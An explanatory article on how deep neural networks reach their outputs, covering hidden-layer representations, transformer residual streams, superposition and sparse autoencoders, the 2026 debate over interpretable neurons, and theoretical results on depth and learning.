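# How deep neural networks form decisions, and which layers matter

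## What happens between a network's input and its output?

A deep neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. The input may be the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and the output a score for each of a thousand kinds of object. The input can also be a passage of text in numerical form, with a score for every word or piece of a word that could come next as the output. Engineers choose the kind of arithmetic and the order of the steps, while a training procedure uses examples to find the numbers that the arithmetic uses. The largest published models have trillions of these numbers.

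The smallest working part is the neuron, or unit. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias) and applies a fixed function to the total. A common choice for that function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive number alone and replaces a negative one with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The number that comes out is the neuron's activation. A layer consists of many neurons that all take the same input list, each with its own weights, so a layer turns one list of numbers into the next:

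h = ReLU(Wx + c)

Here x is the list of inputs to a layer, W the table of weights, c the list of biases and h the list of activations. Each layer's output is the next layer's input, and the number of layers is the network's depth.

The layers before the last one are called "hidden" layers. *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of the 2016 textbook *Deep Learning* by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville, explains that the name comes from the training examples, which don't show what these layers should produce. Each example comes with a right answer, but that specifies only the output of the last layer. Training the network to give right answers also determines what the hidden layers do, so anyone who wants to know has to study them after training.

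Training itself is repetitive. The weights start as small random numbers. The network runs on a batch of examples, and a loss function condenses its errors into one number, J. For every weight w, the back-propagation algorithm computes the slope ∂J/∂w, which is the rate at which the loss would change if that weight grew a little. Each weight then moves a small step against its slope:

w ← w − η · ∂J/∂w

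where η sets the size of the step. This is gradient descent, and training a large network takes a very great number of such steps. The loss of a deep network usually has many valleys, so the procedure carries no guarantee of finding the best weights, and different starting values can lead to different networks. In practice it does reach a low loss.

### A network small enough to check by hand

The same chapter works through an example with only two hidden neurons. The task is exclusive-or, which takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1 and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise.

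No network without a hidden layer can do this. Such a network computes a score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, and the points where the score equals zero form a straight line across the plane of possible inputs. For the line to separate the two classes, the score would have to be negative at (0, 0) and (1, 1) and positive at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The negative cases require b < 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b < 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0. The positive cases require w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, contradicting the previous result. Swapping which class is positive only reverses the signs, so the contradiction remains. A linear model fitted by minimising squared error gives 0.5 for all four inputs.

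Now add a hidden layer with h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), and let the output be h₁ − 2h₂.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | x₁ + x₂ | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | h₁ | h₂ | Output h₁ − 2h₂ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output is correct in every row. The hidden layer maps the four inputs to three points in the (h₁, h₂) plane: (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1). The straight line h₁ − 2h₂ = ½ separates (1, 0) from the other two.

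ReLU makes the problem solvable by changing one number in the table, the −1 in the top row, to 0. Without this change, the hidden points would be (0, −1), (1, 0) and (2, 1), which all lie on one line. The output would have to rise from 0 to 1 and fall back to 0 along that line, which a linear function cannot do. Changing the −1 to 0 moves one point off the line. Stacking more purely linear layers would not help, since a linear function of a linear function is still linear.

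In this example, the pair (h₁, h₂) is the network's representation of the input at the hidden layer. One can treat it as a point in activation space, which has one axis per neuron. A layer of 5,000 neurons gives a point in 5,000 dimensions, where the same geometry applies. A direction in that space is a list of numbers, one for each axis. Multiplying each activation by the matching number and adding the products measures how far the point lies along the direction, apart from a constant factor. The output weights (1, −2) are a direction that combines the two hidden neurons to give the answer. Neither neuron gives the answer alone, because h₁ counts how many inputs are 1, and h₂ is 1 only when both are. In large networks, researchers dispute whether single neurons have a meaning of their own. The hidden layer also loses information, because the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce the same point,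 so no later step can recover which of the two inputs was 1.

A person chose the weights in this example, so the explanation is complete. According to the textbook chapter, gradient descent would usually not find such clean whole numbers, and other sets of weights solve the problem equally well. One hidden layer is enough for exclusive-or, but mathematicians have proved that some other functions need far more neurons in a shallow network than in a deep one.

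### Edges, textures, objects

Most introductions to image-classifying networks describe hidden layers that detect edges first, then textures and parts of objects, then whole objects. This description comes largely from *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013). A year earlier, a network by Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues had won the ImageNet image recognition competition with an error rate of 16.4%, against 26.1% for the runner-up, and there was no clear account of why it worked so well.

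Zeiler and Fergus trained a similar network of eight layers on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. It was a convolutional network, in which a layer slides small grids of weights (filters) across the image and computes an activation at each place. The activations of one filter across the whole image form a feature map. The first layer had 96 filters, each 7 pixels square. To find out what an activation in a later layer responded to, Zeiler and Fergus set all the others in that layer to zero and approximately reversed the network's operations, layer by layer, back to the pixels. This gave a rough sketch of the pattern in the photograph that had produced the activation. They did this for the nine strongest activations of each map in a random sample of feature maps.

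Layer 2 responded to corners and to combinations of edge and colour. Layer 3 responded to textures, such as mesh patterns, and to printed text. Layer 4 responded to dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 to entire objects, including keyboards and dogs in many poses. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018), a review, reports this progression as the general finding of such visualisations. It adds that a different technique, which works from the weights alone and adjusts an image until a chosen activation is high, does not necessarily show edges in the lower layers.

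There were exceptions in the original study too. One layer-5 map responded strongly to photographs with little in common, and the sketches showed that it was responding to the grass in the background. In *Can machine learning for quantum-gas experiments be explainable?*, Spielman and Zwolak (2026) warn of the same risk in networks that sort images of ultracold atoms, where an accurate classifier may be relying on imaging artefacts or background structure unconnected with the physics.

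In another test, Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square over a photograph and recorded how the output changed. For a picture of a car, the strongest layer-5 feature map responded to the lettering, but covering the wheel hurt the classification most. So the feature a layer responds to most strongly may not be the one the classification depends on most.

### Transformers

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one, called its embedding. The network then keeps one vector (a fixed-length list of numbers) at each token position and updates it at each layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) popularised the name "residual stream" for this vector. It has hundreds of numbers in small models and can have tens of thousands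 in large ones.

Each layer has two parts that add to this vector. The attention part carries information between positions. It has several heads that run in parallel, and each head assigns weights to the current position and all earlier ones. The head multiplies the current vector by one learned table to form a query, and multiplies the vector at each of these positions by another to form a key. The better a key matches the query, the larger that position's weight. The head then takes the weighted sum of the vectors, passes it through two more learned tables and adds the result to the stream at the current position.

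The other part is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), also known as the feed-forward block. It works on each position separately and resembles the exclusive-or network: a table of weights, a nonlinear function, another table of weights. In the notation of Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, slightly simplified, layer l does this:

h(l+1) = h(l) + attention + MLP

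where h(l) is the stream on arrival at layer l. The MLP takes as its input the stream with the attention output already in it, and both parts rescale their input to a standard size first. Since every layer only adds, the stream at any depth equals the original embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added. What one layer writes stays there for all later ones unless some layer writes its negative and cancels it.

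OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 has 96 layers. At least one far larger model has about the same number. The Chinese company Moonshot released *Kimi K3* in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion weights, and its model card lists 93 layers.

The network ends with the unembedding, a table with one direction in activation space for every token in the vocabulary. The network measures the final vector at the last position along each direction to get the logits, the raw scores of the possible next tokens. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing each result by their total. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

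Some of the newest models no longer simply add layer outputs together. When a model adds every output with equal weight, each layer's share of the total shrinks as the number of layers grows, as the article *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* explains. Kimi's announcement of the model (2026) describes "Attention Residuals", which selectively retrieve representations from earlier layers. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports the same change in another large model, which computes new weights for each token and uses the plain sum only within groups of four transformer layers. A different design, hyper-connections, keeps several streams in parallel, typically no more than four, and *GHC* (2026) lists recent large models that use a simplified version. The Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models that Csordás and colleagues studied keep the single stream and the plain sum.

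### What counts as a decision

In this section, a network's "decision" means that one output score ends up higher than another, since a network does not deliberate. For one of Zeiler and Fergus's photographs, which shows a dog with a ball, the network scores "pomeranian" higher than "tennis ball". When a grey square covers the dog's face, "tennis ball" scores higher.

When a language model completes the sentence "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to", its decision between the two names is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Only differences between logits matter, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. A difference of 1 makes "Mary" e (about 2.7) times as probable as "John".

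This difference is also a position along a direction. Write u(Mary) and u(John) for the two unembedding directions, and d for u(Mary) − u(John). The logit difference is then the final vector measured along d. And because the final vector is a sum, so is the difference:

logit difference = embedding · d + Σ (attention output · d) + Σ (MLP output · d)

with the sums running over all layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give the general form of this equation. It is exact once the final rescaling of the vector is held fixed. Each term is the direct contribution of one part of the network, and the usual name for the method is direct logit attribution. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025), for instance, applied it layer by layer and found the largest positive contribution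 at layer 9 of the model under study.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) argues that logit differences are the natural unit for this work. A component that raises the logits of "John" and "Mary" equally doesn't change the difference between them, which is right, because it doesn't help choose between the two names. A component that subtracts 1 from the logit of any name that has already occurred twice lowers the logit of "John" and so increases the difference in favor of "Mary" by 1.

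That second component also shows a limit of the sum as an explanation, because it depends on something earlier in the network detecting that "John" occurred twice. If the earlier component writes this information into the stream along a direction orthogonal to d, its own term in the sum is zero, yet removing it would eliminate the later component's contribution. The layers therefore produce the decision jointly, even when the sum divides it exactly among them.

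For any particular decision, we therefore need to find out how the difference between the scores arises step by step from input to output, and which intermediate representations would change that difference if they changed.

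## If every number inside can be read, why is a network hard to explain?

Anyone who runs a network on their own machine can save every weight and activation, so a complete record of a decision is easy to get. For a large language model, that record contains billions of multiplications. It reproduces the logits exactly, but a person who reads it doesn't learn which parts of the input mattered or what would have changed the answer. An explanation has to be much shorter and use units that mean something to people. The network's behaviour alone does little to narrow down what those units are.

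### Different hidden layers, same outputs

Take a network with one hidden layer and no ReLU. It multiplies the input x by a table W₁ to get the hidden vector h, and multiplies h by a second table W₂ to get the output. Now choose any table A that has an inverse, and insert A and its inverse between the two layers:

W₂W₁ = (W₂A⁻¹)(AW₁)

A and A⁻¹ cancel, so a network with weights AW₁ and W₂A⁻¹ gives the same output as the original for every input. But its hidden vector is Ah instead of h.

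For example, suppose W₁ leaves the input unchanged and W₂ computes the sum and difference of the two hidden numbers. If A multiplies the second hidden number by 4, the new output weights divide it by 4 before taking the sum and difference.

| Input | Hidden vector, first network | Hidden vector, second network | Output of both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P = (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 4) | (2, 0) |
| Q = (1, 2) | (1, 2) | (1, 8) | (3, −1) |
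| R = (3, 1) | (3, 1) | (3, 4) | (4, 2) |

In the first network, P lies at distance 1 from Q and distance 2 from R. In the second, P lies at distance 4 from Q and still 2 from R. A researcher who compared hidden vectors would conclude that the first network represents P as more like Q and the second as more like R, yet both networks give the same output for every input. If a weighted sum of the hidden numbers recovers a property of the input in one network, some other weighted sum recovers it in the other. But distances, angles and the meaning of a single hidden neuron can differ between the two.

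In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) derived equations for every set of weights that solves a given task in a two-layer linear network. They examined the representational similarity matrix, which researchers often use to compare networks with one another and with brains. This table lists the inner product of the hidden vectors for each pair of inputs. In one demonstration, the task was to link items to their places in a hierarchy. They found weights that solve it perfectly but whose hidden vectors form the shape of an elephant when plotted. That network's similarity matrix has plenty of structure, but none of it reflects the hierarchy.

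The training data alone determine the matrix under either of two constraints. The first requires the sum of all the squared weights to be as small as possible while the network still solves the task. The second requires the same of a different sum, the squared hidden activations over the training data plus the squared output weights. The hidden vectors can still rotate or flip as a group, but this doesn't change the distances or angles between them. The two constraints generally give different matrices. In the example above, the second sum is 21 for the first network and about 109 for the second network.

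Random noise in the weights favours networks that satisfy the second constraint. Noise in the output weights causes error that grows with the size of the hidden activations, while noise in the input weights causes error that grows with the size of the output weights. For the error to stay low under both kinds of noise, the hidden activations and the output weights must both be small. Noise in the inputs has no such effect, and neither does selecting for low error on new data. In these networks, a good test score is therefore not evidence that the hidden layer has the structure of the task.

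A nonlinear function removes much of this freedom, because most choices of A mix the neurons before the ReLU acts on them, which changes the outputs. Some changes still leave the outputs the same. One can double a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias and halve its outgoing weights, or replace a neuron with two copies whose outgoing weights are half as large. One can also add neurons with any incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero. Such a neuron may respond clearly to some property of the input while contributing nothing to the output. Braun and colleagues also trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits. They then altered it until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing any predicted label on the training set.

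The result shows that an explanation needs evidence from inside the network, because the same behaviour is compatible with many different representations (and, as later work found, with more than one circuit). It doesn't show that real networks have arbitrary insides. The researchers had to search for these elephants, and ordinary training would be very unlikely to produce one. Before they altered it, the digit network had started from small random weights and learned a hidden layer that grouped the images by digit.

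### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neuron the natural unit for an explanation. But many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. For several years, the leading explanation for this was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions.

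Two neurons are enough to show how this could work. Three features can lie in their activation space at 120 degrees to one another, along the directions (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2). If only the first feature is present, the activations are (1, 0). Measuring this vector along the three directions gives 1, −½ and −½, and a ReLU turns both negative numbers into zero. The network has recovered three features from two numbers without error. If the first two features are present together, the vector is (½, √3/2) and the measurements are ½, ½ and −1. Both features now appear at half strength, which is the interference that superposition causes. The scheme works well only if features are sparse, meaning few are present at once. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more directions than dimensions, all nearly at right angles to one another.

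In this arrangement each of the two neurons takes part in more than one feature, so both are polysemantic. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity from superposition, which is only one possible explanation for it. A network could, for instance, have exactly as many features as neurons, all at right angles, but rotated so that each feature involves several neurons. Its neurons would then be polysemantic even though there were enough of them for each feature to have its own.

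If superposition is the right explanation, researchers have to undo it before they can study the features, and a sparse autoencoder is their main tool for this. It is a second, small network that learns to copy the activations x of the first:

h = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dh + c

Here x̂ is the copy, and h is much longer than x, often by a factor of ten or more. In a common version, training minimises the squared difference between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the total size of h, so that only a few entries of h are above zero for any one input. As *Methodological disaster zone* explains, the copy is a weighted sum of the columns of D, so each column is a candidate feature direction and h gives the strength of each. Researchers then name an entry of h based on which texts or images make it large. A transcoder works the same way but predicts an MLP's output from its input, so it can stand in for the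 layer's computation.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network, and some of what it shows may come from its own training rather than from the network being explained. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) collects reports of sparse autoencoders and other methods giving plausible-looking explanations of networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found regions of a dead salmon's brain that seemed to respond to human emotions. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test every explanation against explicit alternatives and to state its uncertainty, as they would for any statistical estimate.

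### The dispute over neurons in late 2026

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata, argues that going through a second network is mostly unnecessary. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a startup that studies the insides of AI models, and had helped establish the evidence that the essay rejects.

That evidence came from InceptionV1, an early image classifier. One of its neurons responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and became the most famous example of polysemanticity. According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), the new interpretation is that the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. A circuit in the same network had seemed to show a car feature spreading into unrelated dog neurons. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah thought the network was storing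 the car feature in superposition and that later neurons would recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit of the same kind.

The essay also reports an experiment in which Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with architectural improvements that later designers had introduced to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the last-layer neurons in the original network were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were in the retrained one. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes remained broadly interpretable, though the smaller ones had less specific neurons, such as one for many kinds of car where larger versions had several for particular cars. This is good evidence that a network of InceptionV1's size doesn't have to be tangled, but weaker evidence about language models, which need to represent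 far more.

Cammarata offers a preliminary audit of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A neuron in most current language models computes two weighted sums of its input, passes one through a smooth function similar to ReLU and multiplies the result by the other. Its activation can therefore be positive or negative, and the audit counts each sign, or "pole", separately. It classes about 90% of poles as having one main job, about 7% as having two related jobs and 2–4% as not yet understood. A pole counts as "interpretable" if an assessor can see one job in what activates it. Cammarata says that the share depends on how weak an activation one counts and on what one regards as one thing, and warns against relying too heavily on the number. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.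 The model, tools and criterion were all different, so the two figures don't show how much more interpretable networks have become.

The essay attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what it calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts by detecting one pattern and extends to related ones during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Under recursive generalization, a chain of small steps like these connects the things that share a neuron. Superposition would instead group unrelated things because they rarely interfere, so the grouping would carry almost no information. After the fact, one can connect almost any two things by some chain, so the convincing test is to follow neurons through training. Cammarata reports doing this and finding recursive generalization everywhere.

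The companion paper replaces the assessor's judgement with measurements. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides each MLP into many smaller ones ("experts") and uses a router to pick a few of them for each token. They tested three things:

- **Sparsity.** They set the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the chosen experts to zero on every pass. The model's loss rose by 2.9%.
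- **Few roles.** They traced which earlier neurons drove each activation and which later ones used it, and grouped the results into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect.
- **Descriptions that predict.** AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and a judge model used it to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. When simulated activations replaced a neuron that the researchers had removed, they repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.

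These are better tests than a glance at examples, because a description can fail them. But random text is an easy comparison. The description "sports" would separate football reports from random text even if the neuron responded only to penalties. The results also apply mainly to strong activations, above roughly the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Tigges and colleagues also say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

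Whether a neuron has one job also depends on whether one looks at its inputs or its output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, judged neurons by what they add to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates for two unrelated questions, one about password cracking and one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases the neuron adds "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the evangelist. An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John. By this output-based measure, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

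#### How many neurons does one token need?

Even if every neuron has a clear description, an explanation may need too many of them. A group that posts as inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, extended the sparsity test to 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion weights. They fixed the permitted rise in loss at the same 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token. Larger models needed a smaller share. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold over the same range, so the number that the model needed went up in every family of dense models (those without experts):

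| Family | Sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

A list of the neurons needed to preserve the largest Gemma 3 model's predictions in general would fill more than 5,700 pages for a single token, at one line per neuron and 50 lines to a page. A choice between two particular words may depend on far fewer neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues had already found that neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders, and had used neurons directly to trace circuits.

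inneratom-ai also checked how much the experts contribute to the picture. Goodfire's 92.2% left out a shared expert that runs on every token. With it included, the same rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. When the group sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. They haven't run this check on the model that Goodfire used, whose routing depends much less on the identity of the token, so it may not apply there.

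The choice of text matters as well. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that a main purpose of this research was to anticipate problematic behaviour in situations nobody has tried. An average over ordinary text is little help with that. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, notes that a neuron's response to a concept is a distribution over a population of inputs that somebody chose. Wilam therefore generates prompts from a declared distribution, draws the set twice, and uses the disagreement between the two draws as the unit of noise.

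#### Is superposition somewhere else?

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, proposes that networks compress features this way in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. Compression is much more useful in the stream because all layers share it, while each layer has its own neurons, usually several times as many as the stream has numbers. Linsefors adds that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that using neurons to correct the errors would probably not be worthwhile. A Goodfire method that breaks a model's weights into simpler components also found fewer active components in the MLPs than neurons, while under superposition we would expect more active components than neurons.

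If this is right, a model can have neurons that are easy to interpret and a stream in which features are mixed together. Reading the neurons would explain what each MLP detects and adds, but researchers studying the stream itself would still need a way to separate its features.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compares the two approaches directly for MLPs, using 13 publicly available transcoders. Many of the learned features closely matched a single neuron in the directions they read from and write to. In late layers, such features made up over half of all feature activations, and 82.8% in the largest Gemma 3 model. The early layers of a smaller Gemma model had almost no such features.

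Shabalin and Piotrowski also retrained transcoders from different random starting points. Of about 32,000 features in the smallest version, 9,800 had a close match in another run, and 7,600 of those were neuron-like. In the largest version, only 22,000 of about a million features had a match. So most of what a large transcoder learns depends on the random start, which makes it hard to regard as a fact about the original network. They conclude that only the neuron-like features are stable, but more than half of the 22,000 matching features in the largest version were not neuron-like by their criterion.

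To measure interpretability, Shabalin and Piotrowski tested how well one can tell the examples that activate one unit from those that activate another. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the examples came from the strongest activations, but clearly worse when they came from the whole range. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature fired on the phrase 75.6% of the time, while the best neuron almost never did. However, a model that kept only its strongest neurons, with a small trained correction, predicted the original model's output probabilities better than a model with transcoders did. Transcoders reproduced the MLP's output better, so some of what they capture seems to have no effect on the model's behaviour.

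The strongest objections to Cammarata are about what follows from all this. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a top model's workings. This contradicts the 90% figure less directly than it seems to, because Cammarata counted neurons whose job can be named, while Hilton was talking about the workings of the whole model. Someone could name the job of every part in a factory and still not know how it makes its product. The measurements since October support Cammarata's narrower claim that strong activations in current models usually have a short description. They haven't shown that such descriptions together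 explain how a large model reaches its decisions.

### No theory says what training will produce

With most machines, one can work out the parts from the design. A neural network's design specifies the architecture, the data and the training rule, but training sets the weights. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that it is hard to get from the design to the weights mainly because of complexity, not opacity. Researchers know the training rule exactly and can record every weight, gradient and activation at every step, which is more than most sciences can do. But the weights all affect one another, the equations are nonlinear, and nobody has found a simple description of data such as natural text.

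They think that a theory is nevertheless on its way, and their best evidence is a set of simplified cases that mathematicians can solve. The deep linear network is one. Its smallest version has a single hidden neuron, with an input weight u and an output weight v, both positive, and has to learn to multiply its input by s. For inputs of standard size, the loss is ½(s − uv)². If gradient descent takes very small steps, the weights change at these rates:

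du/dt = v(s − uv)

dv/dt = u(s − uv)

It follows that u² − v² never changes. If both weights start close to zero, this difference is close to zero too, so u and v stay nearly equal as they grow. Their product a = uv then obeys

da/dt = 2a(s − a)

While a is small, it grows at a rate proportional to s, and it levels off at s. A pattern with twice the s takes about half as long to learn. With suitable data and starting weights, the training of a full-sized deep linear network splits into independent copies of this equation, one for each pattern in the correlation between inputs and outputs. The theory therefore predicts that the network learns the patterns one after another, strongest first. Simon and colleagues note that nonlinear networks behave similarly, often learning simple functions before complicated ones.

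This small case is also relevant to the elephant example. Many pairs of weights have the product s, and the pair with u = v has the smallest sum of squares. Having the smallest sum of squares is the first of the two constraints under which the similarity matrix is unique. Training from small weights ends very near this pair, so here theory does predict which of the equivalent networks training will find.

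A second solvable case keeps the nonlinear functions but assumes that the weights move very little during training. The output is then approximately a linear function of the change in the weights, and one quantity governs everything that the network learns:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

where f is the network's output and ∇f its slope with respect to each weight at the start of training. K is called the neural tangent kernel. It measures how much a training step on the input x′ changes the output for x. From K and the structure of the data, theorists can accurately predict the average error on new examples. The assumption holds in networks whose layers are extremely wide, given the right scaling of the starting weights. But in that limit the hidden representations barely change from their random starting values. The theory predicts the network's performance well in precisely the case where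 its hidden layers have learned no features to explain.

A single setting can affect how easy a trained network is to explain. In an experiment by Simon and colleagues, a network of 200 ReLU neurons learned to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its weights grew a great deal and gathered around the directions of the three neurons. Theorists call this "rich" training. When they multiplied the output by 30, the weights hardly moved, although the loss still fell. This is called "lazy" training. A researcher who looked inside the rich network would find the three directions, but would have little chance of finding them in the lazy one.

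Theories of realistic networks describe regularities more than they derive them. Scaling laws predict how the loss falls as models and datasets grow. Other results let engineers tune training settings on a small model and reuse them on a large one. Researchers have also modeled particular nonlinear effects, such as those in networks that learn modular arithmetic, but Simon and colleagues say that each model covers only part of the subject and that no unified framework has emerged. Researchers do not even agree on how to define "feature learning."

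The theory they expect would mainly describe averages and other coarse statistics of training. They think tracking individual weights is nearly hopeless in systems with hundreds of billions of them. They compare their project to physics, and the study of mechanisms inside trained networks to biology. Even if they succeed, finding out why one model preferred "Mary" to "John" would take experiments on that model.

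## What can many layers compute that few cannot?

In principle, a network with a single hidden layer and enough neurons can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as one likes, a classical result that *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* (2015) builds on. The theoretical case for depth is that a single layer can need an impractically large number of neurons, and that deep networks can learn some tasks from far fewer examples.

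### Folding a line

The simplest example has one input, a number x between 0 and 1. It comes from Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, and starts from a function whose graph looks like a tent. The graph rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0. Two ReLU neurons are enough to compute it:

t(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½)

The output can be fed into a second copy of the same function. As x goes from 0 to ½, t(x) goes from 0 to 1, so the graph of t(t(x)) forms a complete tent. As x goes from ½ to 1, t(x) goes back from 1 to 0, so the graph forms the tent again in mirror image. The two tents have four straight pieces in total. Each further copy doubles the number of pieces, so k copies give 2^k pieces.

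Ten copies give 1,024 pieces. Each copy uses one hidden layer of two neurons, so the whole network has ten layers and 20 neurons. A network with one hidden layer can only output a weighted sum of its neurons. Each ReLU neuron bends at one point, where its input crosses zero, so a sum of m neurons has at most m bends and m + 1 pieces. Such a network therefore needs at least 1,023 neurons to produce 1,024 pieces. Telgarsky proved that a network with l layers of m neurons each produces at most (2m)^l pieces, a limit that grows exponentially with the number of layers but only polynomially with the number of neurons per layer.

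A small shallow network can't even approximate the ten-layer one. If 1,024 evenly spaced points are labelled alternately 0 and 1, the ten-layer network labels all of them correctly. A function with p pieces mislabels a fraction of at least (1,024 − 4p)/3,072. For a network with one hidden layer of 20 neurons, that is at least 30% of the points, compared with 50% for random guessing.

*Benefits of depth in neural networks* (Telgarsky, 2016) extends this to every depth. For any whole number k, there is a function that a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 neurons computes exactly. No ReLU network with at most k layers and at most 2^k neurons gets its average error on that function below 1/64. *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* proves a similar gap between one hidden layer and two. A small network with two hidden layers can express a certain function of d inputs,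 but a network with one hidden layer can approximate it well only if its width grows exponentially with d.

These theorems show that weights exist with which a network can represent certain functions, but not that gradient descent would find them. They also don't show that useful tasks resemble the functions in the proofs. For example, the ten-fold tent swings from 0 to 1 when x moves by about a thousandth, and it isn't obvious that tasks involving photographs or text resemble it.

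### Learning a hierarchy from examples

To study what deep networks learn, Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, designed a family of artificial classification tasks called the Random Hierarchy Model. A program generates each input from the top down:

1. It starts with a class label. Each label has m rules, and each rule replaces the label with a sequence of s high-level features. If the input were a picture, these might be a face, a body and a background. The program picks one rule at random.
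2. Each high-level feature has m rules of its own, which replace it with s features from the level below. The program again picks one at random.
3. After L levels, the input is a string of d = s^L symbols.

The m sequences that can replace the same feature are synonyms. The rules are random but fixed throughout a task, and no sequence can stand for two features. The network receives only the bottom string and has to recover the class.

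With n_c classes, m synonyms per feature, sequences of length s and inputs of length d, there are n_c · m^((d−1)/(s−1)) possible inputs, which is exponential in d. One task had eight classes, eight synonyms per feature, sequences of length two, and three levels. Its inputs were only eight symbols long, but about 16.8 million were possible.

Convolutional networks with L + 1 layers needed far fewer examples than that. The number of training examples at which their test error fell below a tenth of the error from guessing was close to

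P* ≈ n_c · m^L

which is 4,096 for the task above. Since m^L equals d^(ln m / ln s), this is a power of the input length instead of an exponential. Fully connected networks with more than L layers gave similar results. Cagnetta and colleagues tested networks with one hidden layer on tasks with two levels, and set an easier target of 70% of the guessing error. Even so, the number of examples needed grew in proportion to the number of all possible inputs.

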